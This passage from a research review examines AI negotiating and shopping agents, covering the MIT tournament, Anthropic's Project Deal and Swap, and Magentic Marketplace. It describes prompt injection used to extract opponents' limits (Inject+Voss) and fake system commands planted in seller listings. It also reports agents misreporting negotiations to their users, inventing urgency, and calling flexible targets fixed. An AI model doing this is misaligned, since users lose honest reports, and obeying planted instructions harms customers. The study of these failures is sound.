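| Rental contract | +4.52 points | −1.79 points | *−0.33 points* | *+0.20 points* |

Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more agreements. In each of the final scenarios, a point of warmth added about 0.01 to the log-odds of a deal. Fifty extra points would raise an agent's share of negotiations ending in a deal from 68% to about 78%.

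Dominance had no clear link with the agreement rate in any scenario, which qualifies Walsh's account in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents drove more talks into an impasse. Cold agents lost deals, but firm agents that were also friendly did not lose them to the same extent. Dominance went with a larger gain per deal only for the chair and the employment contract, so the evidence that it helps is narrower than summaries of the study suggest.

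Warmth was also associated with a higher joint surplus, by 6.76 points per point of warmth in the employment contract and 10.43 in the rental contract. Among closed deals, the association was indistinguishable from zero (0.06 and −0.14). Warm agents reached deals more often but were no better at finding trades that benefited both sides.

The contracts hardly tested the ability to find such trades. Closed employment deals were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of about 87, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000. An agent's score for value created therefore depended mostly on how often it reached a deal. The satisfaction score has the same problem, because opposing agents gave ratings close to 5.7 after almost every deal, whatever its terms.

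A further analysis that included the opponent's style found that the extra agreements under warm instructions helped the principal but helped the other side more. For the chair, 50 extra points of warmth went with about $3 more for the agent and $4.50 more for its opponent. For the rental contract, they went with about 230 more points for the agent and 325 more for its opponent. The opponent got the larger part of the gain in all four scenarios.

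### How failed negotiations affect the ranking

In negotiations over the table and both contracts, warmer agents have higher average gains if negotiations that end without a deal are counted as zero, but lower average gains if they are left out. For example, a warm seller that closed 75% of its chair negotiations and made $38 on each deal would average $28.50 per negotiation, while a cold seller that closed 60% and made $42 on each would average $25.20. A ranking based only on closed deals would put the cold seller first, and would generally move warm agents down.

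Counting the failures is the right choice here, because a principal whose agent walks away from a chair deal worth $80 in surplus loses the gain. The choice would be less clearly right if the principal could easily try again with someone else. A cold seller who can approach ten buyers may do well with the one who accepts. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves.

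Vaccaro compares the result with Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which "nice" strategies won the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is loose, because Axelrod's players met many times and could punish one another for defecting. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier talks, so warmth cannot have worked by earning later cooperation.

It is also uncertain how much of the effect is due to warmth itself. Nobody assigned styles at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. Therapist 2.0's prompt also included an instruction never to refuse a deal that beat the agent's outside option, which would raise an unfriendly agent's agreement rate too. The entire prompt for an entry called "Loser" was an instruction to negotiate as badly as possible. It scored zero for both warmth and dominance, and any such entries make coldness look worse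 than it is.

The organizers tracked 157 agents across both rounds. After seeing the preliminary results, the entrants made these agents' prompts less warm and more dominant on average. The added dominance may have helped them, at least in the chair scenario, but the reduced warmth probably led to fewer deals in every scenario.

### Getting the other agent to reveal its position

An agent called "Inject+Voss" was one of the highest scorers for value claimed. It used prompt injection, placing text in its messages that the receiving model treated as an instruction, to get opposing agents to disclose what terms they would accept. Pungas, who entered the agent, reports in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* that others often disclosed their limits with little resistance. A human negotiator would probably have recognized the request as improper.

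This score is little evidence of how well Inject+Voss would haggle with an opponent that kept its limits private. Finding out what the other side wants is still a normal part of negotiation, and an agent that protects its principal's limits is better than one that doesn't. All 197 agents ran on the same model and therefore shared many weaknesses, so a method that worked on one opponent was likely to work on most of them. Inject+Voss might have finished much lower in a pool of different models.

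This approach did less well in the overall ranking, which also counted satisfaction, because Inject+Voss was in the bottom 12% on that measure. Before bargaining, the overall winner, "NegoMate", had its agent list its goals, rank the issues and set a walk-away point in notes hidden from the other side. It earned the most points in the contracts and had the second-highest satisfaction score, so an agent could take value without leaving the other agent dissatisfied.

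### How much depends on the person who writes the prompt

With the same model on both sides, average gains on the chair ranged from $9.80 for the worst agent to $49.13 for the best, or from 12% to 61% of the surplus. Deliberately bad entries may have widened that range, so the standard deviation of $4.59, about 6% of the surplus, is a better guide to how much the agents differed. Among the 12 newer models in TERMS-Bench, the standard deviation was about 5% of the surplus. The games differ too much for a precise comparison, but the choice of prompt seems to matter about as much as the choice among good models.

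Neither choice has much effect on the result of a single negotiation. Differences between the agents' averages account for only 1% to 4% of the variation in individual results, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The rest comes from the opponent, the role and chance. Someone selling one chair might not notice the difference a prompt makes, though a firm that runs thousands of negotiations would.

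The entrants may have had less influence than the organizers intended. The organizers report that GPT-4o-mini followed complex prompts faithfully in pilot tests. But Pungas found it hard even to make the agent send a fixed message, and says the competition's surrounding instructions often overrode entrants' prompts.

A second experiment supports the view that the writer matters. Imas and colleagues (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them in an experimental marketplace, with all the agents running on the same model. According to Qian and colleagues' summary of the study, the results varied more than in negotiations between humans, which suggests that differences between the writers carried over into the deals. The wider variation does not prove that some people are better at instructing agents, however, since a model that misreads some prompts would also produce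 it.

The kind of instruction probably matters too. The patience stated in the prompt could greatly affect profit in the supply-contract study, while instructions about style had little effect in Anthropic's staff marketplaces.

### Whether the results hold for newer models

GPT-4o-mini is a poor stand-in for the agents that firms would use in late 2026. In TERMS-Bench it missed nearly half of the possible deals, while the newer models missed very few. In the MIT final, agents closed between 63% and 69% of their negotiations on average, which left a lot of room for warmth to help by preventing failed talks. If newer models close almost every worthwhile deal, that advantage mostly disappears. The columns for closed deals would then be a better guide, and they show that warmth has either no clear effect or a negative one.

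GPT-4o-mini's weakness also affected the prices, because a seller can do well by pushing past the buyer's limit only if the buyer loses track of it. In a sample negotiation, Therapist 2.0 sold the chair and a small cushion for $126, although the buyer could have bought a similar chair from the store for $120. GPT-4o-mini also often signed losing deals in the supply-contract study, unlike the flagship models.

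NegoMate's advantage would probably shrink too, because most leading models now reason step by step by default, whereas GPT-4o-mini does so only when prompted. Similarly, the planning scaffold from Zhu and colleagues mainly helped the weaker models in PieArena.

Prompt injection is likely to work less well against newer models, though the evidence comes from grading rather than negotiation. In *Prompting Science Report 5*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues hid instructions in documents that models had to grade. The instructions raised the scores GPT-4o mini gave by nearly 20 percentage points on average. They had negligible effects on most frontier models, although Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable in some conditions. Experiments in Magentic Marketplace test manipulation more directly by comparing how different models respond to it while shopping.

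The test of Claude Opus 4.5's personalities in AgenticPay showed that the prompt still matters with better models. It may even matter more if a stronger model carries out a good strategy more reliably. To find out, researchers would need to run a tournament with the same set of prompts on several generations of models and report closed deals and failures separately.

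## Anthropic's staff marketplaces: Project Deal and Project Swap

Anthropic had agents trade things that its own employees owned and wanted, whereas the MIT organizers had decided how much every chair and contract was worth. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the first of two such experiments, people with a stronger model made more deals and got better prices than people with a weaker one. Much of that advantage seems to have come at other participants' expense, and people with weaker agents showed little sign of noticing their disadvantage.

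### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered to have AI agents buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for a personal agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents traded in a Slack channel. Software picked agents at random to take turns, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents could not consult their owners, who could not step in.

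Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch runs A and B, but they did not know how the runs differed or which run's deals would be carried out. After they completed a survey about all four runs, Anthropic revealed that run A was the real one, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

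No Haiku agent took part in the real market, so the comparison of the two models comes from deals that nobody carried out. The survey answers still have some value, because when people gave them, any of the four results could be the real one as far as they knew.

### More deals and better prices

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

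| Measure | Effect of having Opus | Probability if no real difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items sold once by each model | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all four markets | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four markets | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

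For the first row, Anthropic compared each person with themselves, so a person with unusually desirable goods could not distort the result. The two estimates for all four markets come from 782 deals and compare prices for the same item, adjusting for the model on the other side of the deal.

Sellers represented by Opus rather than Haiku earned more per item, by roughly 13% of the average price of about $20, and buyers paid less by roughly 12%. In the consumer-price study, a weaker buying agent raised the price by only about 2%. Second-hand goods may leave more room for bargaining skill because they have no retail price to anchor the talks. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. In one negotiation over the bike, the buyer's agent had already written in its listing that it could spend up to $100. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35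 with Haiku, which asked for $40 and came down, and for $65 with Opus, which asked for $60 and let several interested buyers bid the price up.

One of Anthropic's comparisons overstates Opus's advantage over Haiku. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55, but these averages cover different items. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid about $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, so over half of the gap probably reflects differences in what the buyers bought. Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item estimates may be somewhat high, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

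The result agrees in direction with the supply-contract simulation, where GPT-5.2 also took more from a smaller model from the same family. Project Deal adds real owners and goods but compares only two models, both from one company.

### Did the group gain anything?

As in any price-only game, the higher prices only moved money from one side to the other. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the effects nearly cancel. The Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and the Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, for a net rise of 23 cents. Each person has a reason to upgrade, but the group gains nothing on price when everyone does.

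The two extra deals per person could be a gain for the group, because a worthwhile trade benefits both sides. They could also be another kind of transfer. Suppose an Opus seller and a Haiku seller each offer a lamp, and only one buyer wants one. If the Opus seller gets the sale, that seller has one more deal than the Haiku seller, but the market has the same number of deals as if the Haiku seller had made it.

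The totals suggest that a good part of the advantage was of this second kind. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 of them in run A, so the other three averaged 199. The two all-Opus markets, runs A and D, closed more deals than the two mixed ones only if run D had more than 205. If all the extra deals had been new, replacing the 35 or so Haiku agents in a mixed market with Opus would have added about 70 deals, and run D would have needed about 275. Run A had the same people, goods and model as run D and reached only 186.

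A completed deal is also not always a good one. In the real market, an agent correctly guessed its owner's taste but bought a snowboard identical to one the owner already had, which nobody had told the agent about.

The most direct evidence on welfare comes from people's rankings of the bundles they had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku bundle. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. But the sample is too small to rule out a sizable benefit. Even if 70% of people preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

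### People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice

Anthropic concludes that people represented by Haiku agents got worse deals without noticing. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for those made by Haiku agents, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

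Participants could notice the loss more easily than most customers, because they could compare four sets of results for the same goods. Someone who sells a bike through an agent never learns what a better agent would have got. But the loss was small. The average person made between five and six deals per market, so the price effects cost a Haiku user about $15 in total on goods worth a little over $100. Few people could say whether a used bike or a cardboard painting was worth $2.50 more.

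The fairness ratings may be less informative than they look, because the two ends of the scale meant that a deal was unfair to one party or to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, a strong agent would push the rating one way when it sold and the other way when it bought, so the average would stay near 4 even if people noticed every bad deal. If they were the person answering and the other party, the near-tie is better evidence that people did not notice.

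Both the rankings and the satisfaction scores leaned toward Opus, but the survey suggests that any difference people felt was too small to show up in a group this size. Of the 69 participants, 61 answered the ranking question and 52 finished the survey. All the participants worked for the company that made the agents and had volunteered to trade with colleagues, which probably made them more forgiving than strangers. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

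### Aggressive instructions

Some participants told their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, and others told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". One told their agent to act like a weary cowboy, and it did so throughout.

Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item than other sellers, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic estimates that the instruction raised sale prices by about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

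Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. This is probably right for prices, but the study measured the effect of instructions less precisely. Anthropic assigned models at random and could compare the same person with and without Opus, but people chose their own instructions, so Anthropic had to compare different people. The estimated effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of selling an item was 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus. Neither effect is statistically significant, and the estimate for instructions is roughly twice as uncertain. In the MIT tournament, which had a far larger sample, instructions clearly changed how often agents reached a deal.

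### Project Swap: trading books without money

Anthropic also controlled the instructions in a second experiment, *Project Swap*, published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent to a trading floor, where the agents pitched their books, haggled and swapped them. The participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic score how well each agent had served its owner.

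*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports 201 participants. Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to look after their owner while trying to get everyone a book they liked. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions.

Unlike a change in price, a book swap can raise the total value to both sides. Suppose two books are left. Ann rates the thriller 1.0 and the history book 0.8, while Ben rates the thriller 0.9 and the history book 0.2. If Ann's agent insists on the thriller, their scores add up to 1.2. If it settles for the history book, the total is 1.7, because Ann gives up 0.2 and Ben gains 0.7. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cooperative agents in the experiment sometimes made this kind of concession, accepting a book lower on their owner's list so that everyone would get one.

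Colliander reports that ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by six times as much, or about 0.12. If the scale runs evenly from a person's last choice among ten books to their first, one place on the list equals 0.11. Upgrading to Opus would then have moved an agent's owner up by about one place, and ruthlessness by about a fifth of a place.

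These figures measure the advantage to the agent's own user. In a swap, a person can get a better book through a trade that helps both sides or by beating someone else to a popular title, and the figure of 0.12 does not distinguish between the two. Multiplying the gain from upgrading one agent by the number of participants therefore does not give the gain from upgrading everyone.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. An agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, which is fair, but an agent that swaps one book for another it ranks higher will still, on a typical pair, make its owner worse off 39% of the time. The harm is probably smaller than this suggests,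 since agents are most likely to confuse books that the owner likes about equally.

Better bargaining cannot correct an agent's wrong idea of its owner's taste. The agent will use its skill to get the wrong book, and may take it from someone who wanted it. In Project Deal, an agent made the same kind of mistake when it bought a duplicate snowboard.

### What changes when the agent can ask its user

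An obvious remedy is to let agents consult their owners while they negotiate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation. The simulations used eight models and seven games, which included negotiating a price, splitting $100 and dividing camping supplies. The same model bargained on both sides.

In the version without simulated users, each agent's instructions included its user's preferences. In the other version, GPT-5.6 Terra played the user of one agent. That agent had to ask about the user's preferences before the negotiation, could ask for advice during it, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. There were 100 negotiations for each combination of game, model and version, or 11,200 in all.

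The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain varied greatly by game:

| Game | Change in payoff with a user |
|---|---|
| Price of one good | +35.8% |
| Splitting $100 | +25.9% |
| Service contract (hourly rate and duration) | +19.2% |
| Price of a bicycle | +12.4% |
| Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| Dividing camping supplies | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | −0.7% (could be chance) |

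A user's involvement made no clear difference in the last two games, where both sides can gain by trading concessions. It helped most where the two sides were dividing a fixed amount, so most of the benefit probably came from getting a larger share. If every game over the $100 ended in a deal, a gain of 25.9% over an average of $50 would give the side with a user about $63 and leave the other side about $37, so the two sides could not both have this advantage.

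Agents with a user bargained harder. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 without a user, conceded in smaller steps, and usually opened with a more ambitious demand. In 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% without a user, an agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit. For example, one user had called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

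The extra money came from what the user said. When the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared (−0.3%). When the user gave real answers before the talks and stock phrases afterward, the gain was 7.0%, about half the full effect. But the user was a capable language model, so some agents were getting advice from a better negotiator. That may be why GPT-5.6 Terra, which took advice from a copy of itself, gained less than most. A person who knows little about bargaining might add less than the simulated user.

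### Agents that misinform their own users

Pan and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check the transcripts for bad conduct. Toward the user, this meant misreporting the negotiation, claiming to have done something that the agent had not done, or inventing a deadline. Toward the other side, it meant getting the state of the talks wrong, inventing urgency, or offering terms outside the negotiation. The table shows the percentage of negotiations in which an agent did any of these things:

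| Model | Payoff change with a user | Bad conduct toward user | Bad conduct toward other side, without → with a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4% → 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 4.1% → 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% → 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 2.8% → 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 2.9% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% → 3.7% |
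| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9% → 8.1% |

Pan and colleagues call this misaligned behavior, but the categories include ordinary mistakes. The most common fault toward the other side was misstating the facts, for example by saying that an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. Most of these errors brought no benefit, and bad conduct was essentially uncorrelated with payoff across all the negotiations. Longer conversations explain about a third of the increase in bad conduct toward the other side, and the rest remains unexplained. Some bad conduct appeared even when the user said nothing of substance. In one such case, the agent told the user that it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal instead and blamed "the system".

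Haiku 4.5, the weaker agent in Project Deal, misreported the negotiation to its user 46% of the time in Pan and colleagues' games, compared with 15% for the newer and larger Sonnet 5. A user who relies on the agent's own account would have trouble discovering that it is doing a poor job, though people in Project Deal did see the actual results.

Capability alone does not explain these rates, because DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, both built to be cheap, did much better than Sonnet 5. The two OpenAI models had the lowest rates toward users, but the judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favored them. In PieArena, however, OpenAI judges were harsher on OpenAI's own models when counting lies.

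Haiku also gained the most from having a user to consult, and Sonnet 5 the least. If that held when the two models played each other, consultation could narrow the gap between people with weak agents and people with strong ones. The experiment did not test this, because both sides always ran on the same model.

### Asking lawyers how hard an agent should push

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, that the company was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) sums up the question as how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. The uses under discussion included haggling over goods, settling customer-service disputes and asking for a higher salary. Anthropic declined to comment.

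Colliander describes several of the report's ideas. A user might sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

A signed mandate would give the agent clearer limits, but a five-minute conversation was not enough to convey a taste in books, and a form is unlikely to do better unless it includes the right questions. Frequent check-ins would supply missing information and, judging by Pan and colleagues' results, lead to a better price. They would also give an unreliable agent more chances to misinform its user, so the user would need to see the offers as well as the agent's summary.

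If the book market is any guide, clients would lose little under rules against ruthlessness, since ruthless agents gained only 0.02. But such rules would leave the larger advantage in place, because a polite Opus agent could still do much better for its owner than a polite Haiku agent. The Haiku user would not learn this from a code of conduct that treats both agents alike.

The Project Swap researchers suggest rules closer to those for human agents. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its particular client. Such a test would address the book market's main limitation, and Anthropic has already shown one way to run it, by comparing the agent's ranking of a few options with the client's own before trading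 starts.

Vaccaro, who ran the MIT tournament, told the Financial Times that capable models could give skilled representation to people who have never been able to afford it. But the gap in bargaining power could grow, Vaccaro said, if the best agents go mainly to those with the most money.

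## Simulated markets and manipulation: Magentic Marketplace

The agents in Project Deal traded on behalf of colleagues in a single chat channel. In an open market, an agent also has to find the right seller among hundreds, and some sellers will lie to make a sale. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search worked well, and they ignored most of the lies. But every model favored the first proposal it received, whatever its general ability.

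### How customers shop and what the score counts

Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, for example a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent can search for businesses, message them and pay for an order. Each business's agent has access to the menu, prices and amenities, and it answers questions and proposes orders. Bansal and colleagues invented all the customers and businesses for two domains, Mexican restaurants and contractors. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses.

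The score for each purchase is:

customer's utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every item the customer wants and the business has every amenity they want, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, it is worth $22 to the customer. Buying it for $9 gives a utility of $13 if the restaurant is suitable, but −$9 if the customer wants live music and the restaurant has none. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases.

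This score covers only one side of the market. It combines gains from lower prices, which only transfer money from the businesses, with gains from better matches, which create value. Because the simulated businesses have no production costs, the score can't be converted into a joint surplus.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules:

| Rule | Information used | Choice |
|---|---|---|
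| Random, items only | Menus | Any business with the right items |
| Cheapest | Menus and prices | The cheapest of these, whatever its amenities |
| Random, items and amenities | Menus and amenities | Any business that meets every requirement |
| Best possible | Everything | The cheapest business that meets every requirement |

### Good search helps, and more results hurt

In the easier condition, each agent received a list of the three businesses that best matched its request but still had to ask about prices and amenities. According to Microsoft's summary of the project, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare, and GPT-5 came close.

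In the realistic condition, agents wrote their own search queries and received pages of ten results based on menu items. Welfare fell, but all six proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still beat the first two rules in the table. The weaker search reduced welfare more for the open models. Qwen3-14B did badly in both conditions because it often stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without comparing them. The newer Qwen3-4B did much better despite being less than a third of the size.

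When the list of results grew from 3 to 100 businesses, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though an agent can ignore the extra entries. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, had the smallest loss, so general capability did not protect against the decline here.

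### False credentials and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their public descriptions. Some claimed awards and certificates they did not have, some invented many happy customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used text that imitated a command from the system running the agent, a form of prompt injection that Inject+Voss also used in the MIT tournament. The basic version was an instruction to choose that business regardless of other factors, and the strong version added a fake emergency at its competitors. None of this text changed what an order was worth to the customer, so any extra payments it attracted were mistakes.

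| Model | False credentials and persuasion | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | 1.6 of 3 payments went to the manipulator with the strong version, in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Many extra payments | Often redirected all payments |
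| Qwen3-4B | Many extra payments | Often redirected all payments |

Qwen3-14B also paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely paid anyone. Among the other models, resistance to manipulation broadly rose with capability, but not always. GPT-OSS-20b got better results for its customers than GPT-4o in restaurant markets without manipulation, yet it was at least as vulnerable to manipulation.

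Counting payments can't show which of two tricks is stronger if both win nearly every sale. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, instead measured persuasion in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to the first, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, one sentence could therefore be worth anywhere from $1.60 to $21.40 to the seller. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a best-seller claim can carry real information about quality. Most of the models were older, and GPT-4o was the reference.

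### Newer models resist better, until the ranking works against them

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine simulated online stores where the platform itself steers the agent toward certain products, using sponsored listings, biased rankings, fees that appear late, countdowns and popularity claims. Each task has one best product for the user. Models from five families bought it in 78.6% of attempts when the steering was off and 17.3% when it was on.

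These are the success rates with steering on, in the general-retail store:

| Model | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | n/a |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0% | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.7% | n/a |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 51.7% | 90.0% |

Resistance rose with model generation, size and reasoning effort. The rates partly reflect shopping ability, because a model that can't find the best product in a neutral store won't find it in a biased one. Shopping ability doesn't explain Sol's result at low effort, since Sol bought the best product every time when the steering was off.

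Some kinds of steering worked much better than others. With Sol at low effort, sponsored placement alone cut the success rate from 100% to 63%, and biased ranking cut it to 75%. Scarcity and popularity claims, the nearest equivalent to the persuasion in Magentic Marketplace, lowered it by at most 10 percentage points. The strongest 2026 models therefore seem to handle suspicious claims better than a biased order of options.

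A larger store made this weakness much worse. With 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts without steering. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying an acceptable product instead. Li and colleagues then added software that made the agent commit to the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying, which raised Sol's success rate to 80%. In the smaller store, a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 4% with the same software.

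### Why the first proposal usually wins

Stopping too early was also the most consistent fault in Magentic Marketplace. Bansal and colleagues recorded whether agents accepted the first, second or third proposal to arrive. Agents accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 100% of the time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 60% in the contractor market, where it accepted the third proposal 13% of the time.

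This rewards speed over quality. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $10 after one second and another offers the same meal for $8 after three. An agent that accepts the first offer immediately pays $10 before the cheaper offer arrives. The second restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by cutting its price further. If all agents behaved this way, businesses would have little reason to compete on price.

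The experiment does not show how much customers lose when agents accept the first proposal they receive. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical, and the proposal test seems to have used the same set-up. If so, the three offers were equally good, and customers lost nothing by taking the first. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why longer lists reduced welfare, because agents that contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to receive a bad proposal first. They did not test this separately.

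A transcript in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) shows related behavior. Three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The seller's agent pursued only the highest bidder, whose limit was $25.40, and never approached a buyer who could have paid $40.11. The agent captured 1.5% of the available surplus.

Capable models can compare offers properly when they see them side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to choose between real New York hotels and then swapped the order. Five small or old models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 chose based on the hotels themselves, and the more capable ones did so more consistently. The frontier models in Magentic Marketplace likewise showed almost no preference for the business at the top of the search results. They struggle instead to decide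 when to stop looking, which a test with all the options on one page cannot detect.

No published test has repeated the three-proposal experiment with 2026 models. The closest is Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up in which GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each tried to buy one product from a seller run on Gemini 3 Flash. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit. GPT-4.1 failed to gather information or push for a better price in 95% of negotiations. The three newer models usually did both, but all four models closed nearly every deal at a price that left the buyer almost none of the surplus.

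Microsoft interprets this as a failure to act in the user's interest. But Gemini 3 Flash played both sides in some of these negotiations, so the same model that got almost nothing as a buyer got almost everything as a seller. The role and the high opening price must explain much of the result. In TERMS-Bench, where newer models also played the seller, they took more than half of the surplus. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its share by 12 percentage points, but the same instruction barely helped GPT-4.1.

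### Double auctions, and what happens when everyone can see

An agent that accepts the first offer demands too little, but *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that ten recent models can also demand too much, especially when they know exactly what a deal is worth to the other side.

One of their tests is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers all name prices at the same time. Three buyers each want one unit of a good, and three sellers each have one to sell. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The agents can't talk, and the auction has only one round.

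An invented example shows how greedy pricing can destroy value:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to buyer | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Cost to seller | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Possible gain | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Modest prices (bid / asking price) | 80 / 40 | 72 / 48 | 65 / 55 |
| Greedy prices (bid / asking price) | 60 / 55 | 58 / 60 | 56 / 62 |

All three pairs trade with modest prices, and the joint surplus is 120. With greedy prices, only the first pair trades, and the surplus falls to 60. The second pair misses a gain of 40 because the two sides' prices are 2 apart.

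Erdogan and colleagues ran 30 such markets with the same model in all six roles. In one version, agents saw only how the buyers ranked by value and how the sellers ranked by cost. In another, they also saw every exact value and cost. These are the efficiencies for five of the ten models:

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
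| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

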